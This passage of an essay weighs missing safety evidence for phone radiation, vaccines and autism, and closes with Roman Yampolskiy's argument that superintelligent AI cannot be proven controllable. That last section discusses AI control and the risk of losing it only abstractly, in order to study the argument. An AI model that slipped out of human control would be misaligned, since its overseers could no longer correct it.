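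The weakness of COSMOS is its small number of tumours. After about seven years of follow-up, 149 participants had developed a glioma, only 20 of them in the heaviest tenth of users, so the confidence interval for that group includes an 86% increase. Pooling COSMOS with the two earlier cohorts gives a tighter estimate of 0.94 (0.84–1.04) for people who had used phones for ten years or more, but no separate estimate for the heaviest users among them. The critic Joel Moskowitz and others called COSMOS methodologically flawed in a letter to the journal, and Feychting and colleagues replied.

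Karipidis and colleagues checked whether the long-term risk depended on the quality of the studies. The relative risk of glioma after ten years was 0.95 (0.85–1.05) in studies with a low risk of bias and 1.63 (1.38–1.94) in those with a moderate risk of bias. The overall figure of 1.13 fell to 0.97 when they left out one study by Hardell and Carlberg. Karipidis and colleagues concluded with "moderate certainty" that phones probably do not cause brain tumours.

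A reader who distrusts their grading of the studies can therefore reach a different answer. The Canadian public health researcher John Frank and six co-authors, including Moskowitz and Hardell, objected in *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al* that serious flaws undermined the review's conclusions. Another critique is titled *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation provide no assurance of safety*. It cites reports of cancer and reproductive harm in animals at doses that regulators consider safe, so its argument does not rest only on the lack of proof of safety.

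Whether the human studies demonstrate safety depends on how much harm people have in mind. COSMOS participants developed glioma at a rate of about 8 per 100,000 a year. The review's upper limit for users as a whole, an increase of 13%, would add about one case per 100,000 a year, or one per 1,900 people over 50 years. The studies therefore rule out a large average risk, but they cannot show that the added lifetime risk is below one in 10,000. Hansson's rule about background rates implies that studies of this kind could not show that even if phones were harmless.

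### What brain tumour rates rule out

National cancer registers provide a check that does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to take part. If phones caused many brain tumours, the rate in the whole population should have risen after nearly everyone began using them. Let e be the share of people who have used a phone long enough for it to matter, and RR their relative risk. If nothing else changes, then

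new rate / old rate = 1 + e × (RR − 1)

If 80% of people are long-term phone users and phones raise their risk of brain cancer by half, the national rate goes up by 40%, which would show up in any cancer registry. Yet according to an FDA web page quoted in The Daily Beast's *RFK Jr.’s Health Department Secretly Scrubs Its Own Science*, US rates of brain and other nervous system cancers showed no widespread rise in 30 years and had fallen for the last 15 or so.

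The formula can also give an upper limit on the relative risk. If a rise of up to 5% could have gone unnoticed in the registries, the relative risk for long-term users is at most 1 + 0.05 / 0.8, or about 1.06. This limit is too low if something else was reducing brain tumours at the same time. If other causes had lowered the rate by 10%, a relative risk of 1.14 would have kept it level. Three simulation studies that Karipidis and colleagues reviewed made this comparison more carefully, and all three found that a relative risk above 1.5 after ten years of use was incompatible with the recorded rates of glioma.

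That is strong evidence against the doubled risks in the Swedish studies, provided those risks apply to ordinary long-term users. Karipidis and colleagues also recalculated the average without five studies whose results exceeded 1.5, and got 0.95 (0.86–1.05). This is weaker evidence than the rates, because dropping only the highest results lowers an average whether or not the risk is real.

The registers are much less informative about a small group of very heavy users. If a tenth of the population has a relative risk of 1.4, the national rate rises by only 4%. The registers also cannot yet exclude an effect that takes 40 years to appear. Critics add that a total may hide opposite trends in different types of tumour. Alasdair Philips and colleagues reported in 2018 that glioblastoma, the deadliest glioma, had more than doubled in England between 1995 and 2015, while malignant brain tumours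 as a whole had barely changed. Better scans and more precise diagnosis could have moved cases from other categories into glioblastoma, which would explain why the total stayed flat. The increase needs an explanation, but it does not show that phones caused it.

### Radio waves and rats

The most important evidence for the critics comes from animals. In 2018 the US National Toxicology Program (NTP) published a study that cost over $30 million. It exposed rats' whole bodies to phone signals in ten-minute bursts spread over about 18 hours a day, from before birth until they were two years old. The rats absorbed 1.5, 3 or 6 watts per kilogram of body weight. The usual limit for whole-body exposure of the public is 0.08 watts per kilogram.

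The NTP found "clear evidence" that the radiation caused malignant schwannomas, tumours of the cells around nerves, in the hearts of male rats. It also considered brain gliomas in the males related to the exposure. The results for female rats and for mice were equivocal, according to *Evaluation of the genotoxicity of cell phone radiofrequency radiation*, a paper on genetic damage from the same project. Critics of phones stress that acoustic neuromas come from the same type of cell as the heart tumours.

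A small difference in the control group would have weakened the evidence. In the group with the highest dose of one signal, 6 of 90 males had a heart schwannoma, compared with none of the 90 controls. By a simple test that ignores how long the animals lived, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 70 times. If one control rat had developed the tumour, as expected from the laboratory's past rate of 1.3%, the figure would have been about once in 17. The exposed males also lived longer, and rats tend to develop these tumours late in life. Only 28% of the controls survived to the end, compared with half or more of the exposed males.

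Researchers in Japan and South Korea therefore repeated part of the study with a single dose level of 4 watts per kilogram and about 70 male rats in each group. Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026) reported the Japanese results in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*. The three groups were exposed rats, rats in the same equipment with the signal off, and rats in ordinary cages. One rat in each group had a heart schwannoma. One exposed rat and two in ordinary cages had gliomas. The Korean team's paper, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of the carcinogenicity and genotoxicity*, also found no significant change in tumours.

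Moskowitz objected that the Japanese study was too small to refute the NTP's result. It is too small to do so alone, but it is still some evidence against that result. The NTP's results at 3 and 6 watts suggest that about 4.4% of male rats would develop a heart schwannoma at 4 watts. If that is the true rate, a group of 68 exposed rats has about a 19% chance of containing one case or none. If radiation has no effect and the rate is 1.3%, the chance is about 78%. The Japanese finding is therefore roughly four times as probable if the radiation is harmless, and the Korean finding is also more probable in that case. Imaida and colleagues accept that very small increases "cannot be completely ruled out".

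Microwave News' *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026) reports further complaints. Its sources said the Japanese team had planned to expose some rats to 6 watts but dropped the idea. The two teams had also planned to combine their data, which would have made small effects easier to see, but neither paper explains what happened to that plan.

Official reviewers disagree about the animal evidence as a whole. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, a 2025 review for the WHO by Meike Mevissen and colleagues, found with "high certainty" that the radiation increased gliomas and heart schwannomas in laboratory animals. Australia's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, replied in *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer* (2026) that Mevissen's team had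 relied too heavily on two studies, one of them the NTP's, and would have to change its conclusion in light of the new results. ARPANSA is not neutral, since Karipidis works there and had publicly criticised Mevissen's review. But its point about the new data still holds, because Mevissen's team could not have considered studies that appeared later.

### When a new signal needs new evidence

Most of the long-term phone use in COSMOS was on early analogue phones or 2G, the digital system of the 1990s. Since then 3G, 4G and 5G have followed, roughly one per decade. Anyone who requires 15 years of cancer data on each generation will never have it for the phones currently on sale, because the next generation arrives before the study can finish. This is true whether or not the phones are harmful, so s and f are both zero and the missing study is no evidence of danger. The same problem arises with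 any product that changes faster than researchers can study it, including AI models.

Whether old evidence applies to a new signal depends first on the dose. Feychting and colleagues report that the brain absorbed orders of magnitude more energy from a 2G phone held to the ear than from a 3G phone. If harm increases with the energy absorbed, studies of heavy 2G phone users were a stronger test for harm than studies of people using later phones will be.

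The frequency of radio waves determines how deeply they penetrate the body. Much of 5G uses frequencies near those of earlier phones or Wi-Fi, so the older evidence applies directly. Some 5G networks use much higher frequencies, above 24 gigahertz. At 30 gigahertz, the waves deposit most of their energy within about a millimetre of the skin's surface, so almost none reaches the brain. At these frequencies, the brain tumour studies provide more than enough reassurance about the brain but little evidence about the skin and eyes, which absorb the energy instead. For those organs, researchers need measurements of heating and studies of people with similar exposure, such as radar workers.

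The physical reason for doubting that radio waves damage DNA also applies at higher frequencies. A photon in a 30-gigahertz wave has about 30 times the energy of one in a 900-megahertz phone signal, but still only about 1/80,000 of the energy needed to knock an electron out of a typical molecule.

Critics reply that radio waves may act through a mechanism nobody has discovered. Mevissen and her co-authors point out that without knowing the mechanism, scientists cannot be sure that absorbed energy is even the right measure of dose. The pattern of pulses, which differs between generations of mobile networks, might matter more. This is a fair reason to continue monitoring, but it also weakens the case against 5G. If results for one signal do not apply to another, the NTP's results from rats exposed to 2G and 3G signals are not evidence about 5G. Critics who apply the worrying studies of old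 phones to new ones should also apply the reassuring studies, unless some specific difference justifies excluding them.

Studies of other kinds of signals can make an unknown effect less likely. Di Gravio, Elliott and Muller (2025), in *Personal radio use and risk of cancers among police officers*, followed 48,457 British police officers and staff, whose radios use a different signal from phones, for a median of 11 years. They found no association between radio use and cancer, although only 146 of the cancers were in the head, neck or central nervous system. In Medical Xpress' *Mobile phone users who talk longer do not have a higher risk* (2024), Maria Feychting said her team would keep following the COSMOS participants because phone technology keeps changing and some of the tumours are very rare. Such follow-up can reveal a problem without anyone having to assume one in the meantime.

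### How people understand precautionary advice

The Stewart group recommended precautions although it thought harm unlikely, but the public may take such advice as a sign of danger. Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz tested this in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005). They gave people information about mobile phone technology, and some versions also described precautionary measures. Those who read about the measures tended to see phones and their transmitters as more dangerous. Reading about the measures did not increase trust in the authorities, and in some cases lowered it.

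*When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (2013), by Wiedemann, Schütz and colleagues, reported weaker results from a later, larger experiment in nine countries, which tested several kinds of precaution and several ways of describing them. The effect differed between countries and was often absent, so the results only partly supported the main hypothesis. But there was no sign that hearing about precautions reassured people, as officials often hope it will.

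It can be rational to worry more after hearing precautionary advice. Suppose that authorities issue such advice about 80% of dangerous technologies and 40% of harmless ones. For someone who knows nothing else, the advice doubles the odds of danger, so a probability of 5% rises to about 9.5%. It is a mistake to apply this reasoning when the authorities have explained that they are acting only because of gaps in the research, since a reader who already knows about the gaps learns nothing more about the danger from the advice. Officials can make this mistake less likely by stating how probable they think the harm is, as well as what people should do.

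### Withdrawn web pages in the United States

US health officials have become less reassuring about mobile phone radiation, though no new finding of harm explains the change. In October 2025 the FDA's website still said that nearly 30 years of evidence had not linked phone use to health problems such as cancer. By mid-January 2026 the agency had removed the page. Newsmax's *HHS to Launch Study on Cellphone Radiation Health Risks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA. He said that the FDA had taken down "old conclusions" while HHS studied gaps in knowledge, "including on new technologies". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had long said that phone radiation causes cancer.

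Other parts of the department kept their statements. The National Cancer Institute continued to say that the evidence so far suggests phones do not cause cancer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was more guarded, stating on its website that "more research is needed" before anyone knows whether phones affect health. Erzen's article *HHS to Study Cellphone Health Risks, as FDA Scrubs Online Safety Claims*, written for a campaign group that Kennedy used to chair, presents the removal of the FDA page as a sign that federal policy is shifting and quotes the group's view that decades of research already point to harm.

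On 17 September 2026, HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on the health effects of electromagnetic fields. IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) doubted that the inquiry would add much to what studies had already shown. The inquiry could still be useful if it leads to research on the heaviest phone users or on high-frequency 5G, where there is the least evidence.

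The FDA has withdrawn its main statement that phones are not linked to cancer. The spokesman explaining the removal mentioned only gaps in knowledge, and officials can remove a page for that reason whether phones are safe or dangerous. A new study that prompted the withdrawal would be a reason for concern, but he mentioned none. The removal therefore gives almost no reason to think phones are more dangerous than they seemed in October 2025, when the page was still up and the studies behind it were the same.

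## Vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025, about two months before the FDA removed its page on phones, another agency in Kennedy's department changed its advice on vaccines. The website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had previously said that studies had found no link between autism and vaccines or their ingredients, as Koda reported for CNN. According to the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, which reflects the change, the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

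Researchers have been testing the suspicion that vaccines cause autism for more than 25 years. It became famous in 1998, when *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010. Suspicion then moved to thiomersal, a preservative containing mercury, and later to the aluminium salts that many vaccines contain to strengthen the immune response. Each new version of the suspicion needs new studies, as each new generation of phones does, although the suspicion has changed more than the vaccines have.

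### What the CDC asserts and what it suggests

The CDC asserts on the page that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, and that its old statement therefore lacked a basis in evidence. It doesn't assert anywhere on the page that vaccines cause autism. It is true that studies have not ruled out a link if ruling it out means reducing its probability to zero, which no study can do. But it doesn't follow that the old statement lacked a basis in evidence, because doctors call a claim evidence-based when good evidence makes it probable enough to rely on.

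The CDC states only that safety is unknown, the second of the three conclusions people draw from a missing demonstration, but the rest of the page will lead many readers to the first, that vaccines are dangerous. The CDC writes that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link, that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a part, and that autism has become more common since the 1980s as infants have received more vaccines. It concedes that correlation does not prove causation. Doctors widened the definition of autism in those same decades, and infants receive vaccines so often that the first signs of any developmental condition will frequently appear soon after a dose.

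The CDC also dismisses the reassuring MMR studies as observational research that cannot prove causation, yet offers observational results as grounds for suspicion. These positions can be consistent, since weak evidence can justify a new study without justifying a conclusion. But presenting weak signs of harm next to criticisms of strong evidence of safety can mislead readers into thinking the evidence on each side is about equal.

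*Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026) reports that several experts consider the phrase "not ruled out" a rhetorical trap. They compare it to asking for proof that a person cannot fly, and say that science can still reject a hypothesis once enough evidence accumulates. The maker of an untested drug could make the same objection to a demand for proof, so defenders of vaccines need to say how large a risk their studies would have detected.

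### The header and its footnote

The CDC kept the old header, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", and added an asterisk, although in the new text below it the agency described that claim as not evidence-based. Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate health committee, had voted to confirm Kennedy as health secretary after Kennedy assured him that the CDC would keep such statements on its website. In a footnote on a copy of the page from April 2026, the CDC said it had kept the header because of an agreement with the committee's chair.

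The footnote changed in July 2026, when Cassidy was deciding whether to support Erica Schwartz, the nominee for CDC director. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (Owermohle, 2026) quotes him calling the edit a sign of good faith. Three days later, a CNN interviewer asked him whether the edited page was a good-faith attempt to stop spreading misinformation, and he said it was not, according to *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again* (Mother Jones, 2026). He also told reporters that talks about the website would continue (Owermohle, 2026, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*).

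In the edit, the CDC replaced the mention of the agreement with a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism" and that it would update the page as reliable evidence became available. A copy from early September 2026 still contains the rest of the November text, including the claim about what studies have not ruled out.

The new footnote is also a poor reason for doubt. Researchers can test whether vaccinated children develop autism more often without knowing every cause of autism, and they already know a good deal about the causes. In twin and family studies, inherited differences account for most of the variation in who develops autism, and Rubio's article mentions biological features of autism that doctors can detect before birth.

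### "Inadequate to accept or reject"

The best support for the CDC's new position comes from official reviews of vaccines against pertussis, or whooping cough. In a 1986 law, Congress told HHS to examine whether these vaccines were related to 11 illnesses and conditions, including autism. The Institute of Medicine reported in 1991 that it had found no data on whether they were related to autism.

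In 2012 an Institute of Medicine committee considered whether DTaP, the newer combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, causes autism. It found one study, which reported an association. The committee gave the study no weight because it relied on a federal database of voluntary reports and had no unvaccinated comparison group, and judged the evidence "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship. Reviewers for another HHS agency reached the same conclusion in 2014 and again in 2021, when they found no new studies.

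The 2012 committee could find that the evidence convincingly supported a causal link, favoured accepting one, favoured rejecting one, or was inadequate. It started each inquiry from a neutral position and moved only if the studies were good enough. The "inadequate" verdict on DTaP therefore describes the state of the research and does not mean that the committee thought harm as likely as not.

The committee's other verdicts show how often this happens. In its report, *Adverse Effects of Vaccines*, it judged 158 pairs, each consisting of a vaccine and a possible harm:

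| Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Evidence convincingly supports a causal link | 14 |
| Evidence favours accepting a link | 4 |
| Evidence favours rejecting a link | 5 |
| Evidence is inadequate to accept or reject a link | 135 |

These figures give a rough estimate of s, the chance that a harmless vaccine would have an accepted safety demonstration by now. If "favours rejecting" counts as a demonstration, only 5 of the 140 pairs without support for a link have one. If all 140 are harmless, s is about 3.6%, and the lack of a demonstration can raise the odds of harm by at most 4%. If only half are harmless, s is about 7% and the odds rise by at most 8%. A person who thought there was a 2% chance that DTaP causes autism should therefore raise that to no more than about 2.2% on learning that the Institute of Medicine had found the evidence inadequate.

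MMR and autism is one of the five pairs in the "favours rejecting" row. The CDC points out that the committee set aside all but four of the published MMR studies because of serious flaws. But discarding poor studies is part of a reviewer's job, and the remaining four were strong enough for the committee to reject a link. The CDC also acknowledges that official reviewers rate the strength of this evidence as high.

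Later research also answers the CDC's complaint that the MMR studies fail to account for vulnerable subgroups. In a Danish study published in 2019, Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 children born between 1999 and 2010. Those who received MMR developed autism at 0.93 times the rate of those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The researchers separately checked children with autistic siblings or other risk factors and found no increase among them either. The study could still have missed a small group whose vulnerability nobody knows how to recognise.

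The CDC is right that there is less evidence on DTaP than on MMR. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a statement about every vaccine, and few researchers have studied the infant vaccines one at a time. A more careful page would have included the strong evidence that MMR does not cause autism, the indirect evidence on the other vaccines, and the reasons for thinking a link unlikely.

The CDC is wrong to say that no studies support the claim that the infant vaccines do not cause autism, because several studies support it indirectly. Some vaccines against pertussis, hepatitis B and Haemophilus influenzae type b (Hib) used to contain thiomersal, so children who received more thiomersal had usually received more of those vaccines. The encyclopedia article *Vaccines and autism* notes that a 2004 Institute of Medicine committee favoured rejecting a link between autism and vaccines containing thiomersal.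 An older CDC fact sheet, *Vaccines and Autism*, lists research that the agency conducted or sponsored and concludes that vaccines do not cause autism.

In 2013, DeStefano, Price and Weintraub took another indirect approach, comparing how many antigens 256 autistic children and 752 other children had received by the age of two. Antigens are the substances in vaccines that provoke an immune response. The older pertussis vaccine contained thousands of them, far more than most other vaccines, so any harm from overloading the immune system should have been clearest in children who had received it. The two groups had received similar numbers of antigens.

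In one survey, parents whose children received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month were three times as likely to report autism as parents whose children received it later or not at all. The HHS reviewers judged this insufficient to establish a link because it was a single survey that relied on parents' reports. It is still direct evidence about the vaccine, so it is a better reason for concern than the lack of studies.

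### Aluminium and 1.2 million Danish children

The largest recent test concerns the aluminium salts in DTaP, pneumococcal and some other vaccines. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson, Bech Svalgaard and colleagues, July 2025) used Danish national registers to calculate how much aluminium each of 1,224,176 children born between 1997 and 2018 had received from vaccines by age two. The amount ranged from zero to 4.5 milligrams, partly because Denmark changed its vaccines over those years. The researchers then looked for later diagnoses of 50 chronic disorders: 36 autoimmune, 9 allergic and 5 neurodevelopmental, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

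The researchers expressed the results as hazard ratios, which compare how quickly diagnoses accumulate in different groups. For neurodevelopmental disorders, the hazard ratio was 0.93 for each additional milligram of aluminium (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 0.97), meaning that children who had received more aluminium were diagnosed slightly less often. For most individual disorders, the researchers could exclude an increase of more than 10% or 30% per milligram, depending on how common the disorder was. They could not exclude small increases, especially for rare disorders.

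Delayed vaccination is a more plausible explanation than aluminium protecting the brain. Some parents may delay vaccines when a child is already ill or developing slowly, which would leave more children with problems in the low-aluminium group. This bias could also hide a small harm. If it lowered the hazard ratio by 10%, a true ratio of 1.03 per milligram would appear as 0.93.

The study has other limits. Only about 1% of the children had received no aluminium at all, so it mainly compares larger amounts with smaller ones. It would miss a harm that came entirely from the first dose, or from an ingredient unrelated to aluminium. In the main analysis the researchers followed the children only to age five, and many autistic children are diagnosed later. American children receive more aluminium than most Danish ones. The CDC cites an estimate of 4.925 milligrams by 18 months under the 2019 US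 schedule, slightly above the top of the Danish range.

A study that rules out all but a small relative increase in risk can still leave room for many extra cases of a common condition. The CDC estimated in 2025 that about one in 31 American eight-year-olds, or 3.2%, is autistic. A 10% increase would add about three autistic children per 1,000, and hardly anyone would call even one in 10,000 negligible. The Danish study makes a large effect of aluminium very unlikely, but no study of this kind could exclude every effect that would matter to parents.

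### One result out of many

The CDC cites the same Danish study as a reason for concern. In a supplementary analysis of children born between 2007 and 2018, each additional milligram was associated with a statistically significant 67% increase in Asperger's syndrome, which Danish doctors recorded separately from other forms of autism. The CDC also mentions somewhat higher rates of neurodevelopmental conditions at moderate exposure, but admits that the rates did not rise steadily with the dose.

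A 67% increase would be alarming if researchers had set out to test that one disorder in that one group. But the Danish team tested 50 disorders and then repeated analyses in different groups. By the usual convention, a comparison has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result when there is no effect, and a 2.5% chance of producing one in the harmful direction. For 50 independent comparisons of harmless exposures, the chance of at least one false sign of harm is

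1 − 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 72%

The true figure differs because disorders overlap, and the extra subgroup analyses raise it. Even if aluminium harms children in some way, the chance of at least one worrying result cannot exceed 100%, so finding one is at most about 1.4 times as likely if aluminium is harmful as if it is harmless.

This reasoning would not apply to someone who had predicted the increase in Asperger's syndrome beforehand. For a prediction about one disorder in one group, the chance of a false alarm is only 2.5%. But critics picked out this result after seeing the others, and the overall result for neurodevelopmental disorders went in the opposite direction. It would be reasonable to check for the increase again in another country's registers, with the analysis fixed in advance.

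Kennedy had demanded in August 2025 that the *Annals of Internal Medicine* retract the study, and the journal refused. Anders Hviid, the study's senior author, said in a written response to Kennedy's opinion piece that none of the criticisms had substance, Reuters reported. He acknowledged that the study had no unvaccinated control group, because so few Danish children are unvaccinated. He and his co-authors base their conclusions on the main analysis and the pattern across all the disorders, and treat isolated results from the secondary analyses with caution.

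### What it costs to exclude a rare harm

Vaccine makers have sometimes produced much tighter bounds, at great expense. In August 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. A difference that small could easily have been due to chance.

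Within a year, doctors had reported enough cases for the CDC to recommend suspending the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999. Later estimates put the added risk near one in 10,000. At that rate the earlier trials would have contained about one extra case, so they had almost no chance of revealing the problem.

RotaShield's successors needed much larger trials. By the rule of three, a company needs 30,000 vaccinated infants without a case to bring the upper bound on the risk to one in 10,000. But some infants develop intussusception without any vaccine, so researchers also need a placebo group of similar size. The RotaTeq trial enrolled about 68,000 infants, and within 42 days of a dose, six cases occurred in the vaccine group and five in the placebo group. The Rotarix trial enrolled about 63,000, and within 31 days of a dose, six cases occurred in the vaccine group and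 seven in the placebo group.

Even this didn't rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, because the confidence interval for Rotarix still included about two extra cases per 10,000 infants. After both vaccines went on sale, monitoring of far more infants revealed a small risk, which the CDC puts at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 US infants. Authorities kept recommending the vaccines because they prevent tens of thousands of hospital admissions a year in the United States alone.

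The withdrawal of RotaShield also left children in poor countries waiting years for a replacement, although for many of them the vaccine's known danger was much smaller than the danger of going without it. Parashar and colleagues estimated in 2003 that rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year worldwide, or about one child in 293 by the age of five. Few of those children lived in the United States, where treatment for dehydration is easy to find. An added risk of one in 10,000 could be too high for an American infant but well worth taking where the disease often kills.

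### Placebo trials of established vaccines

Critics of the vaccine schedule want similar trials for vaccines already in use. *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule*, a January 2026 announcement, called for better science, including "placebo-controlled randomized trials" and long-term observational studies. In it, HHS asked its agencies to fund such research on every vaccine on the schedule.

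A good argument for randomisation is that it spreads cautious parents and sick children equally between the groups, which removes the bias that may have affected the Danish figures. Critics also point out that some vaccine trials compared the new product with another vaccine, or with an injection containing the same aluminium salt. Such a trial cannot reveal a harm that both injections cause.

A new placebo trial would leave half of the children without protection that doctors know works. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, normally requires researchers to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. It allows a placebo when no proven treatment exists, or when there are compelling scientific reasons for one and participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm. The 1954 polio vaccine trial met this standard because children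 had no other vaccine, and the rotavirus trials also met it. A trial would not meet it if researchers withheld the measles or pertussis vaccine in a country where those diseases circulate.

The number of children in such a trial depends on the size of the effect. If p₁ is the share of children in the placebo group who develop autism and p₂ the share in the vaccine group, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

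children for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Suppose that 3.2% of children develop autism without the vaccine:

| Increase caused by the vaccine | Extra cases per 10,000 children | Children needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 320 | about 1,400 |
| 50% | 160 | about 4,700 |
| 10% | 32 | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 3 | about 9.5 million |

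A trial could thus detect a doubling of autism quite easily, so placebo trials are not always too small. But studies of MMR have already ruled out an effect much smaller than that. A trial that could detect a 1% increase would have to enrol more children than are born in the United States in two and a half years, and researchers would have to wait about eight years for most of the diagnoses. To detect an added risk of one in 10,000, like RotaShield's, they would need nearly 100 million children.

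A larger trial would harm more children in the placebo group. If 50,000 children went without the measles vaccine and 2% of them caught the disease, there would be 1,000 cases. Measles kills between one and three of every 1,000 children who catch it, so the trial would probably cause at least one death. Many parents would also have their children vaccinated during an outbreak, which would mix the two groups and make any difference between them harder to detect.

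For most established vaccines, s and f are both close to zero, so the lack of such a trial is almost no evidence of danger. Researchers can still learn more without leaving anyone unprotected. They could randomly assign children to effective vaccines with different amounts of aluminium, or compare children born just before and just after a country changes its vaccination schedule.

### The executive order of August 2026

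On 10 August 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14420. The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) bases the new policy on an HHS assessment that found that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer nation and more than twice as many doses as some European countries. The order's opening statement of purpose gives this comparison and parental choice as the reasons for the policy, and includes no finding that any vaccine causes harm.

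According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), the main change is a cut from 18 to 11 in the number of diseases that all children should be protected against. MundoNow's *Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) explains that the other immunisations, such as those against hepatitis B, rotavirus and influenza, are for high-risk groups or for families who choose them with a doctor. The order also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella injections once US suppliers offer them, and for each childhood vaccine to be given at a separate visit where feasible.

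When Trump signed the order, he repeatedly suggested that the number or timing of vaccines could play a role in rising rates of autism, according to AP's *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines* (2026). Cassidy replied that vaccines do not cause autism and that the president lacked the expertise to make such changes.

Splitting MMR would replace one of the most thoroughly studied vaccines with three products that no company sells in the United States. Anyone who distrusts MMR because nobody has ruled out every harm has more reason to distrust the single injections, for which there is much less evidence. Public health experts told AP that spacing out vaccines also gives children more time to catch a disease between visits. An infectious disease physician writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Executive Order on Vaccines Bypasses an Evidence‑Based Process* that US measles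 cases were at their highest since 1991 when Trump signed the order, and that no new evidence had prompted it.

The physician explains that the order cannot by itself change which vaccines doctors recommend or schools require. States decide which vaccines schoolchildren need, and the order only advises them to reconsider their laws. But it also directs the Justice Department to support some challenges to state rules on religious and medical exemptions. Federal recommendations customarily need the approval of the CDC director.

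HHS had already tried to cut the list of universally recommended vaccines in January 2026. A federal judge blocked that change in March, in a lawsuit by the American Academy of Pediatrics and others, as Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) reports. The plaintiffs had argued that officials broke the law on how agencies make decisions, so the injunction does not settle any question about vaccine safety. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) concludes that the August order is unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, because of the earlier court decisions and because states increasingly set their policies without following federal advice. All the vaccines were still available in mid-October, according to MundoNow. HHS had 90 days from the signing of the order to present plans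 for carrying it out.

### Kennedy's search for a link

In April 2025 Kennedy promised that his department would know by September what had caused the "autism epidemic". That September, Trump and his health officials warned pregnant women about paracetamol, citing disputed studies, and announced no finding against vaccines. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported the following August that the research Kennedy was conducting in private had yet to produce evidence linking vaccines to autism.

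A federal advisory committee on autism has been arguing over which studies to include in its annual review. Erzen's *'Words on Paper Cannot Relieve My Daughter's Suffering'* describes a meeting at which one member urged the committee to examine 250 papers on whether vaccines can cause autism. Committee members and the public had submitted more than 500 nominations of articles.

Kennedy's team has not demonstrated that vaccines cause autism, which is some evidence that they are not a major cause. He has long believed in a link, and his department has money and access to large medical databases. If vaccines were a major cause of autism, there might be a 60% chance that his team would have announced some evidence by August 2026. If they were not, there might still be a 20% chance, because a team that expects a link can find one by accident. On those figures, the lack of an announcement is half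 as probable if vaccines are a major cause (40%) as if they are not (80%), so it halves the odds that they are. The inference would be weaker if the team had barely started its analyses, which outsiders cannot check while the work remains private.

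## The claim that advanced AI can never be proven safe

Vaccine researchers can compare children who received a vaccine with children who did not, but nobody can run such a comparison for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, because nobody has built it. Some computer scientists go further and argue that nobody could demonstrate its safety even in principle. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he asked how humanity could stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He searched the literature for a proof that this problem can be solved and found none.

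### From a missing proof to a ban

Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible, and writes that the absence of a proof "speaks loudly about inherent dangers" of creating superhuman intelligence. The publisher's announcement of his 2024 book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, adds that nobody should develop the technology without such a proof. He thus draws conclusions about both the danger and what to do from the same lack of proof.

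The rule of conduct has some support of its own, since nobody gets a second attempt after an extinction, but the inference about danger is weaker. In 2020 the field was small, and its members disagreed about what the problem was (Yampolskiy lists more than 30 definitions). Suppose that, if control is possible in principle, there was a 5% chance that somebody would have proved it by then. The missing proof then raises the odds that control is impossible by about 5%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly says that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence of its difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility. Yampolskiy also reports that earlier writers who thought AI uncontrollable had no proofs either, so in 2020 both sides could have cited the lack of proof, as both sides did with breast implants.

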